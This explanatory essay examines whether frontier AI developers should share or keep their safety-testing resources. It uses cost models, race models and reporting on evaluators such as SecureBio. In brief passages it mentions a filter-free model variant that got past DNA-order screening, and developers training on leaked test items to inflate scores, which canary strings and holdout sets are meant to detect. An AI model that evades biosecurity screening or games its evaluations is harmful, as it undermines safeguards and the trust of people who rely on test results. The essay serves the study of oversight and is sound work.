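# Sharing or Keeping Safety Resources Among AI Developers

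## What safety resources are and the ways to share them

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them. This testing takes computing power, skilled people and time to work with the model, all of which are scarce. The question of who gets to use them arises mainly among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their safety resources are the computing power, staff, tests, tools and information used to find and reduce the risks of AI models. A developer can keep these resources under its own control and for its own models, which is called internal retention. The alternative is pooling, in which the resources benefit more than one developer's models through an exchange, a common fund or an evaluator that several companies share.

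OpenAI's upcoming model Astra shows how the two uses can conflict. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement of August 7, OpenAI announced that a few days of internal testing had changed its view of the model. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level it reserves for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI responded by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

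Outside evaluators needed time with the same model. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio got four days and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

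An engineer who spends a week on her own company's tests cannot spend that week helping an outside evaluator set up or testing a rival's model. The machines used for testing are limited in the same way. If OpenAI had lent out part of its testing staff in July, it would have had to call them back in August or test Astra with fewer people. A developer that expects such surprises may hold back resources it could have shared, because it is unsure how much its own next release will need. This can be called "precautionary retention," though the term is not established.

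### What each resource does in a test

In a typical safety evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that operate them.

Testers need computing power to run the model. A single question costs little, but answers vary between runs, so testers repeat them. A task in which the model works for a long time with software tools costs far more than a question. Developers already pay part of the cost of outside testing. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses when running AI companies' products.

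Staff write the tasks, draw out what the model can do, and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says that people who can both draw out a model's abilities and bring deep knowledge of a field such as biology are scarce. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio tripled its headcount in 2025 and could then run more large projects in parallel, which suggests that a shortage of staff had been limiting its work.

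Tests and tools are the question sets, simulated environments, scoring rules and supporting software. They are a separate resource from staff. OpenAI used both for Astra, running automated benchmarks, some public and some private, as well as assessments led by experts.

A developer also has to give testers access to the model, and what they can learn depends on the kind of access and the version. Black-box access only lets testers send requests and read the answers, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's inner workings. Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered. SecureBio had this problem when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with older models on two biology tests. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the material, yet scored higher than the new model on the part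 they did answer. SecureBio therefore asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how one such version, the "railfree" variant, found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

Finally, information such as earlier test results, incident reports, logs and records of decisions helps testers choose their tests and check that they are testing the version customers will get.

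Evaluation capacity is the amount of model testing that a given set of people, tools and computing power can do in a given time. The scarcest input limits it. For example, an evaluator that lacks a virologist cannot make up for it with spare processors.

### What a second user takes away

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. An expert's time and processor time are both rival. A written test is largely non-rival, because its owner can share a copy and still have the original. For example, SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Union contract for technical help with AI safety. Under the contract, SecureBio is to build its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the European Commission's assessment framework, which won't take the test away from anyone else. The contract also requires new custom tests and studies comparing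 models' scores with those of human experts, and this work takes staff time no matter how many people have a copy of the existing test.

Model access falls in between. Many testers can query the same model, but every query uses computing power, and every outside team needs someone at the developer to set up its access and answer its questions.

Tests seem easier to share than people's time, but some lose their value once they are widely known. If a developer trains a model on the questions, deliberately or because they have leaked onto the web, a high score is no longer good evidence of ability. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that no outside body sees, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks in circulation has probably been trained on them. SecureBio also plants canary strings,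 distinctive bits of text that help to reveal a leak. It withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers, reports only summary statistics so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids training on any part of its tests. Another reason to keep biology tests secret, as Brundage and colleagues point out, is that the questions and answer keys may themselves contain information too dangerous to publish.

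The owner of a secret test has to run it on the other party's model with its own staff, or at least supervise the run, rather than hand the test over. So although the test looks like a non-rival good, sharing it is a service with limited capacity, and developers have to wait their turn.

### Five arrangements, from the inside out

The developer's own safety team works most closely with the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the team first tests whether the model has crossed some threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, then tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

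Two developers can also work with each other directly, mainly through cross-testing, in which each runs its own safety tests on the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of competition law, Felstead (2025) argues that direct dealings allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. He also lists shared computing infrastructure for safety work, which would help smaller developers most.

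Developers can instead set up a joint organization, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. Through an arrangement like this, companies can contribute money without sharing their engineers or machines.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. SecureBio and METR are examples, and each works with several developers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs for such evaluators, which are checking the developer's own tests, applying independent methods to the same claims, and supplementing the internal team with expertise or with extra capacity "during periods of intensive testing". Only the third is meant to reduce the internal team's work. The other two can add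 to it, because somebody at the company has to supply documents, prepare model versions and sit for interviews. Brundage and colleagues expect more thorough audits to take more of both the company's and the auditor's capacity. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited engagement lasting from several weeks to a few months costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

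Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are the furthest from the company. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues note that this testing found problems that the developers then addressed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of this work. The institutes also share resources with one another. Nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a common network since November 2024, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At a meeting in Seoul, members showed each other their evaluation tools, according to the UK institute, and finished a first guide to good practice for third-party evaluators.

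### How private and shared resources differ

A developer with its own testers decides what they test and when they start and stop. When an outside evaluator does the testing, control is divided. SecureBio insists on choosing its own methods and writing its own public reports, but the developer still controls the model and therefore the schedule. Control over publication is also divided. A redaction right lets a developer remove specified information from an evaluator's report before it is published. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but does not let them hide poor results.

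Priority in a shortage may matter more to a developer than any of this. Unlike an internal team, a shared evaluator has several clients, and if two of them plan releases for the same fortnight, one will have to wait or accept a smaller test unless their contracts settle the order in advance. Evaluators currently have little time to plan for such clashes. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the short notice to the companies' bargaining power. If he is right, training more evaluators would not solve the problem, because even a well-staffed evaluator would get just as little time with the model.

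An internal team knows the system better than outside evaluators do. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. But an outside evaluator that has worked with several developers can compare them and notice a problem that each company on its own would mistake for a quirk of its own model.

A developer's safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early so that a product can ship. Outside evaluators are more independent, but how much more is open to question. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that its access to unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. A rival developer has conflicting incentives, because it gains nothing from a clean result and might gain from a bad one, but also knows that its own model will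 be tested next.

Testing can also leak secrets, since whoever tests an unreleased model learns something about it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the concern that information will pass from one client to another when several companies use the same auditor. They suggest borrowing the "clean teams" used in corporate mergers, which see confidential material but take no part in decisions that could exploit it. Yet they also count it as a benefit that shared auditors carry good safety practices from one company to the next. No contract fully removes this tension, because the line between a good practice and a trade secret will not always be obvious.

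The last difference is in how mistakes spread. If every developer relies on the same evaluator and its test misses a dangerous ability, every developer misses it. Separate internal teams make different mistakes, but each may repeat its own for years. Felstead favours joint testing partly because it exposes blind spots peculiar to one company. Pooling guards against one company's errors as long as several evaluators with different methods remain, but this protection weakens as the industry settles on one evaluator.

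### Information, pauses and joint audits

People often discuss sharing safety resources together with other kinds of cooperation, such as sharing information. Sharing information means passing on what somebody has already learned, such as a near miss, a test result or a method that worked. This takes little capacity. The main worry is who else might learn it, so Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from biological safety tests into what developers should tell the public, what they should share only within trusted expert networks and what they should keep private. Sharing resources means providing people, machines or tools for a test that would otherwise be smaller or not happen. Tests involve both kinds of sharing, which is one reason they cause so many problems.

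Developers could also agree to slow down. Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, other developers hear of the result and pause similar work, and all resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. Competitors who agree to this are agreeing to limit output, and US courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. This is why there is interest in a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified conduct from liability, in this case cooperation between competitors. By contrast, lending a rival an engineer involves no agreement to delay a product, and a developer can postpone its own release without anyone's consent if its tests are unfinished.

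Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party gathers evidence to provide assurance that an organisation's claims are accurate or that it meets relevant standards. They do not define a joint audit of several developers. Their nearest term is a consortium, which refers to two or more organisations that conduct audits together with none of them in the lead, so it describes cooperation among auditors. For pooling among developers, a more useful meaning of "joint audit" is one audit of two or more developers, with a common scope and method and a single set of conclusions.

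A joint audit involves more than hiring the same evaluator. If SecureBio tests one company's model in April and another's in July under separate contracts, the two tests share SecureBio's staff and perhaps its questions, but the access, time allowed and redactions can all differ. A reader comparing the reports may then be unable to tell whether one model is safer or was just tested for less time. A joint audit would reduce that doubt, but both developers would have to make models and staff available on the same timetable, which is hardest to arrange when one developer is about to release a model.

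## Why a developer shares or holds back

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four frontier developers and one of them can build a test for a dangerous ability. Building the test costs that developer 1 unit, and the finished test is worth 0.4 units to each of the four. The total value is 1.6, so the group gains 0.6 overall. But the developer that builds the test loses 0.6, while each rival gains 0.4 without spending anything.

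Economists call this a public-goods problem. If each of the four developers contributes one such test, each pays 1 and receives 1.6, a gain of 0.6. A developer that leaves the work to the other three pays nothing and gains 1.2. If nobody else contributes, a developer that builds a test loses 0.6. So a developer that considers only its own gains and losses won't contribute, whatever it expects the others to do, and if all four reason this way, no tests are built.

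Helping rivals can also hurt the provider directly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer, so a company that publishes it may weaken its commercial position. If the provider loses business worth a tenth of what the three rivals gain from the test, its loss grows from 0.6 to 0.72.

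A developer will do some safety work even if rivals copy the result, because the work benefits the developer too. Delaney and colleagues write that it can improve a developer's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found that 39 percent were about improving human feedback and none were about the safety of many AI systems interacting. They did not expect the companies' incentives to study such interactions to grow much. The count is more than two years old and excludes unpublished work, so it may partly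 reflect what the companies like to publish.

### The terms of cooperation

Rivals who would all gain from cooperating can sometimes change the payoffs so that each of them wants to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out five factors that make this more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which is a different thing from lending resources to a rival, but their arithmetic works for both. Let a be a company's payoff if it and the other company both cooperate, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if only the other cooperates, and d its payoff if neither does. If p is the chance it gives the other company of cooperating, it should cooperate when

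p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The five factors are high trust (p is high), shared upside (a is high), low exposure (b is not much of a loss), low advantage (c is low) and shared downside (d is low).

In the example with four developers, if the three rivals all contribute or all hold back, a is 0.6, b is −0.6, c is 1.2 and d is 0. The left side is 1.2p − 0.6 and the right side is 1.2p, so contributing leaves the developer 0.6 worse off, however much it trusts the rivals to contribute. If only developers who contribute may use the tests, c falls to 0, and contributing is the better choice when p is above one half. If the four also agree that nobody starts work until everyone has signed, b rises to 0, and contributing is better whenever there is any chance that the others will sign.

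When developers share the cost of a safety test, a rule that denies the test to non-payers does more than goodwill to get them to contribute. But a developer without the test may release a model that nobody has checked for the dangerous ability that the test detects. If an accident at one company would bring harsh regulation, or worse, on all of them, the contributors may prefer to give the test away. A rival that expects them to do so has no reason to pay.

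Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated dealings, because a company that lets others down can expect the same treatment later. They recommend pooling widely useful work, such as common benchmarks and datasets for safety research, if this complies with competition law and creates no security problems. They also concede that ideas, data and code are often hard to separate from a company's product plans, and that treating cooperation as all or nothing is a simplification. The simplification is serious for shared testers, because a developer might promise a rival four testers and send only two when its own release runs into trouble. It would have neither kept the bargain nor clearly broken it, and the rival couldn't easily tell whether the shortfall was justified.

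### What a race adds

Safety work takes time, which matters more in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

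When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The two effects balance when s = μ / (e × n), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With four teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Halving either the enmity or the number of teams lowers it to 50 percent.

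Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries and by merging projects. But in their model, a leader also has reason to be careful about what it shares. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that makes the second team more capable shortens its own lead and then takes fewer precautions. Sharing a test that only reveals dangers would not have this effect, but sharing engineers or processors might, if the second team can put them to other uses.

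Their most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the example with four teams, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 80 percent if each team learns its own capability, and is also 80 percent if everyone's capability is public. This would count against cross-testing, since testers learn how capable the rival's model is. Later work suggests the opposite. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 working paper in which openness about capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees winning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed pace. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment,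 because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also means that both firms hold back under a wider range of conditions. If pooling speeds up safety research, it could therefore make restraint easier as well as models safer. But we can't use the model to decide who should pay for faster progress, because it assumes that safety advances without either firm spending anything.

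Even a large increase in safety work may not offset the effects of racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the baseline, each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising the safety share to 25 percent at every lab lowers the chance to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on how much goes to capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between the two measures is more informative than the exact percentages. On these assumptions, pooling safety resources could reduce the danger considerably but still leave most of it in place.

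Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share a fixed stock of industry resources, they devote less of it to safety and more to speed. A pool of safety resources among many small developers would have to counteract this shift.

### Holding a reserve

A developer may also keep resources back as a precaution, even if a rival would pay full price for them. The newsvendor rule from inventory theory is a standard way to analyse such a choice. It is named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will turn up.

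Let an evaluator-week be one week of a trained tester's work, together with the machines it takes. The developer keeps q weeks for itself, lends the rest, and has to decide before it learns its own need. Every week it turns out to lack costs it 9, through a delayed release or a missed danger. Every week it keeps and does not use costs it 1, which is what it would have gained by lending that week. Now consider keeping one more. If the need turns out to exceed q, the extra week saves 9, and if not, it forfeits 1. Keeping more pays until the two balance, which happens when

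P(need ≤ q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + value of lending) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

So the developer keeps enough to cover its needs nine times in ten. Suppose the need follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 weeks and a standard deviation of 30. The ninetieth percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so q, the amount the developer keeps, is about 138 weeks. If the standard deviation is 60, q rises to about 177 weeks, even though the mean is still 100. With 150 weeks available, the developer would lend 12 in the first case, but in the second it would lend nothing and want 27 more.

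These numbers are also invented, and the model illustrates precautionary retention rather than describing any company. It shows why a reserve can look like hoarding. On average, about 40 of the 138 weeks go unused, and a rival that is short of testers will notice those 40 weeks but not that even 138 are too few for one release in ten.

The rule also suggests that a developer would lend more if lending were more valuable. If its value rises from 1 to 3, the reserve falls from 138 weeks to 120. If the developer can call its testers back at short notice, and this reduces the loss caused by a shortage from 9 to 4, the reserve falls to 125. Better forecasting can reduce the reserve further than either change, since lowering the standard deviation from 60 to 30 frees 38 weeks. But OpenAI changed its view of Astra's cyber capabilities after only a few days of testing, which suggests that forecasts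 can be poor until quite late.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 gives a 5 percent chance that the need is below zero, which is impossible, and it may greatly understate how large real surprises can be. The cost of a shortage is even harder to estimate. A developer bears the full commercial cost of a late release but not all the harm from a missed danger, much of which would fall on the public. It may therefore keep a reserve mainly to protect its release date, and still test less than the public would want.

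A brief search found no published model of how a developer decides how much testing capacity to keep and how much to lend to rivals. The closest is Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, in which one lab divides scarce computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a deadline represents the rival that might overtake it. The lab lends nothing, but the model includes other uses for spare processors, which seldom sit idle. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that also serves customers and trains new models, so a borrower has to offer more than those uses are worth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) covers a different choice between private and shared provision, in which competing firms that build products on the same AI model can do their own safety training or pay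 the model's provider, which is their supplier rather than a competitor, to do more.

### What a pool saves

If two developers' needs each have a standard deviation of 30 weeks, they must hold about 277 weeks of reserves in total if they plan separately. If they share one pool and their needs are independent, about 254 weeks give the same protection, because one developer will often need little in a month when the other needs a lot. The standard deviation of their combined need is then about 42 weeks. If their needs always peaked together, it would be 60 weeks, and the pool would have to hold the full 277. The table extends the calculation to four developers and to partly correlated needs.

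| Weeks needed to cover nine cases in ten (invented numbers) | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reserves | 277 | 554 |
| One pool, independent needs | 254 | 477 |
| One pool, correlation of 0.5 | 267 | 522 |
| One pool, needs that peak together | 277 | 554 |

Developers probably often need safety resources at the same time. A developer that sees a rival preparing a release has a reason to bring its own forward, and both then want testers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies grow more alike. Similar models may also share weaknesses, so if someone finds a way past one model's safeguards, every developer will want to check its own that week. Incidents can also reduce the supply of testers, as the halt to external tests in 2026 did.

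Still, developers' needs are unlikely to peak together every time. Some incidents involve only one company, and testing a model's biological knowledge requires different people than testing its hacking ability. Developers could also book slots with a shared evaluator well ahead, though competition law limits how far rivals may coordinate their release dates. If the correlation between their needs is 0.5, two developers save about 10 weeks by sharing, less than half of what they save when their needs are independent.

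In the last row of the table, the pool is as large as the two separate reserves, but a developer with its own reserve knows it can use 138 weeks, while a pool member's share depends on the rule for dividing them. If that rule is vague, a cautious developer will keep some testers back anyway, and the pool will lose part of the saving that made it worth joining.

### Cheaper computing power

A common fund could also give developers cheaper computing power, in the hope that they will spend some of it on safety. Jensen and colleagues show that this can make a safe outcome less likely. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. The result depends on how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power spent on each (α and β, respectively), and on how much harder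 safety becomes as performance rises (θ). For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a safe outcome less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power of α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5 instead, they rise by about 19 percent. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at many settings and checked that each of their claims held, but did not prove the claims mathematically.

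Their results on subsidising a single developer are also mixed. A very large subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer has enough resources both to win and to be careful. But a small subsidy can reduce safety, and subsidies often do harm even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

A fund could require that its processors be used only for safety tests, which are voluntary for these developers. But a developer that receives 20 weeks of free processor time for testing can move 20 weeks of its own from testing to training. The restriction works only if the developer must also maintain its own spending on safety. The problem is smaller with people, since a visiting virologist is of little use for training a larger model.

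### The case for keeping resources inside

A developer's own testers can start on the day a new version is ready, without waiting for a contract, a security check or a place in a queue. A standing agreement would remove some of these delays for outside testers, but it would not give them the internal team's knowledge of the system.

Losing that knowledge may take up more time than a pool saves. In the example of two developers with independent needs, the pool does in 254 weeks what separate teams do in 277. If pooled testers do 8 percent less work per week because they have to learn an unfamiliar system each time, the saving disappears. Longer placements would reduce this loss, but a tester who spends a year with one developer is unavailable to the others.

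Security is a harder objection to answer. Besides trade secrets, outside testers may learn how a developer defends its model, which can help someone attack it. The risk depends on the work. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, relatively unproblematic to publish, but think some research on resisting attacks is safer kept private. Testers can also work on the developer's premises and machines. This protects the model better than sending it out, but testers can still remember what they learned.

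Sharing a safety test can also expose the lender to liability. If the test misses a danger and people are hurt, they may sue the lender as well as the developer that released the model. The two companies can agree in advance who will pay, but their contract cannot stop an injured outsider from suing either of them. Keeping safety work in-house also carries a legal risk, since a court might ask why a developer turned down help that could have prevented the harm.

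The last argument for keeping safety resources private is that separate teams use different methods. Suppose four models all have the same dangerous ability, and any given test has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If all four developers rely on one shared test, it has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger in all four models. If each uses its own test and the tests fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is only 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one misses it is 34 percent. Separate tests therefore protect well against the whole industry failing at once, but a shared test is safer if a single dangerous release is enough to cause the disaster. That is the case in Gan's race model, where a catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all.

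### The case for pooling

Developers can share and still use a variety of testing methods. Suppose two teams with different methods test every model. If each team has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger in a given model, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. With four models, the chance that they miss the danger in at least one is about 4 percent. This is the best reason for pooling, because spending more on one method cannot achieve the same gain if that method cannot detect the danger. In practice the gain will be smaller, because testers read the same research and move between the same few organisations, so they are likely to share some blind spots.

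Pooling also saves money on work that every developer would otherwise do for itself. If a test costs 1 and is worth 1.5 to each of four developers, then without sharing all four will build it, spending a total of 4 where 1 would have been enough. Some of this duplication is useful, since a second team that builds the same test from scratch may find a mistake in the first team's version. A fourth version is harder to justify when some areas of safety have had almost no work.

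A good result from an outside tester is also more convincing than one from the company selling the model. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who cannot judge how safe a model is cannot pay more for a safer one. Credible testing would therefore give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety. But sharing a testing body among developers does not guarantee that it will be credible. Askell and colleagues note that in the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear institute and can impose real penalties.

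Weaker firms have the most to gain from shared safety resources. A developer with no biologists will learn more from a week with a virologist than one that already employs ten. The stronger developer also gains from helping if an accident at the weaker one would hurt everyone. However, help may narrow the gap between them and make the race fiercer. Jensen and colleagues find that when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidising the less productive developer does worse than subsidising its stronger rival, and when the reduction is greatest, subsidising neither is best. Their subsidy makes computing power cheaper, which can help the weaker firm catch up. A stronger developer that wants to help without speeding up the race would do better to lend a virologist than to provide computing power.

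## Computing power and staff kept inside the company

A developer that keeps its safety resources to itself still has to protect them from its own product teams. One way is to announce how large they will be. OpenAI did this on July 5, 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making such systems follow human intent, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on a vast amount of computing power.

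### The 20 percent pledge

In the opening paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, and further down it added "over the next four years". The percentage applied to computing power secured by July 2023, so machines acquired later did not count. OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" included capacity it had ordered but not yet received. It promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the Superalignment team. The team was its "chief basic research bet", but it expected many other teams to contribute.

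Some invented numbers show how much the pledge left open. Suppose OpenAI's machines in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year and its capacity then doubled every year, giving it 1,500 units over four years. A headline in the South China Morning Post presented the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which would be 300 units. Reserving a fifth of the original machines for four years would provide 80 units. If the pledge meant a fifth of one year's work on those machines, spread over the four years, the effort would get 20 units, or 1.3 percent of OpenAI's four-year total.

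Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it never got close to 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. It could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. One source said there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

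The team did finish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but another said it had been there from the start. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to argue successfully for its share.

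Leike announced his resignation on May 17, 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. The parts of the reply that Kahn reports do not mention the 20 percent.

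Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement supports their account of the shortage. The shortage doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI could have claimed that most of the computing power was still to come, since fewer than eleven months of the four years had passed, or that other teams' alignment work counted towards the promise. Outsiders could have checked only if OpenAI had published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, which work counted, and how much that work had used so far. Without those figures, the only evidence came from people who had asked for machines and not received them.

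### What developers disclose in 2026

Anthropic has gone further and published the share of computing power that it actually used for safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 17, 2026, the company proposes to measure three things, including how computing power is allocated. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research by AI agents, which are AI systems that complete long tasks with little supervision, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it put work that advanced safety and capability equally under capability, as Soni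 reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic's 6 percent is hard to compare with OpenAI's 20 percent. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, regardless of how it would otherwise have used that power. Anthropic's figure leaves out the machines that serve customers and covers a single week. The same safety work would make up a smaller share in a week when Anthropic was training a large model.

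Dollar figures are scarcer. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Reuters had already reviewed a draft that contained no figure for Anthropic's spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The returns on that spending were unclear, and safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

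The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of this had gone to research, and the July week was typical, 6 percent would be about $540 million. The real amount was probably smaller, since some of the spending went to serving customers, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

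Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The number who work on safety does not seem to be public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published a current safety budget, a count of safety staff or a share of computing power comparable to Anthropic's.

In November 2026, OpenAI released some internal measurements of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, but these indicate capability rather than safety spending. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Concern about informing competitors may also discourage developers from publishing how they divide their computing power. Counting published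 papers is a poor substitute for that information. Only nine of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about safety evaluations, but a developer can run many evaluations without writing a paper.

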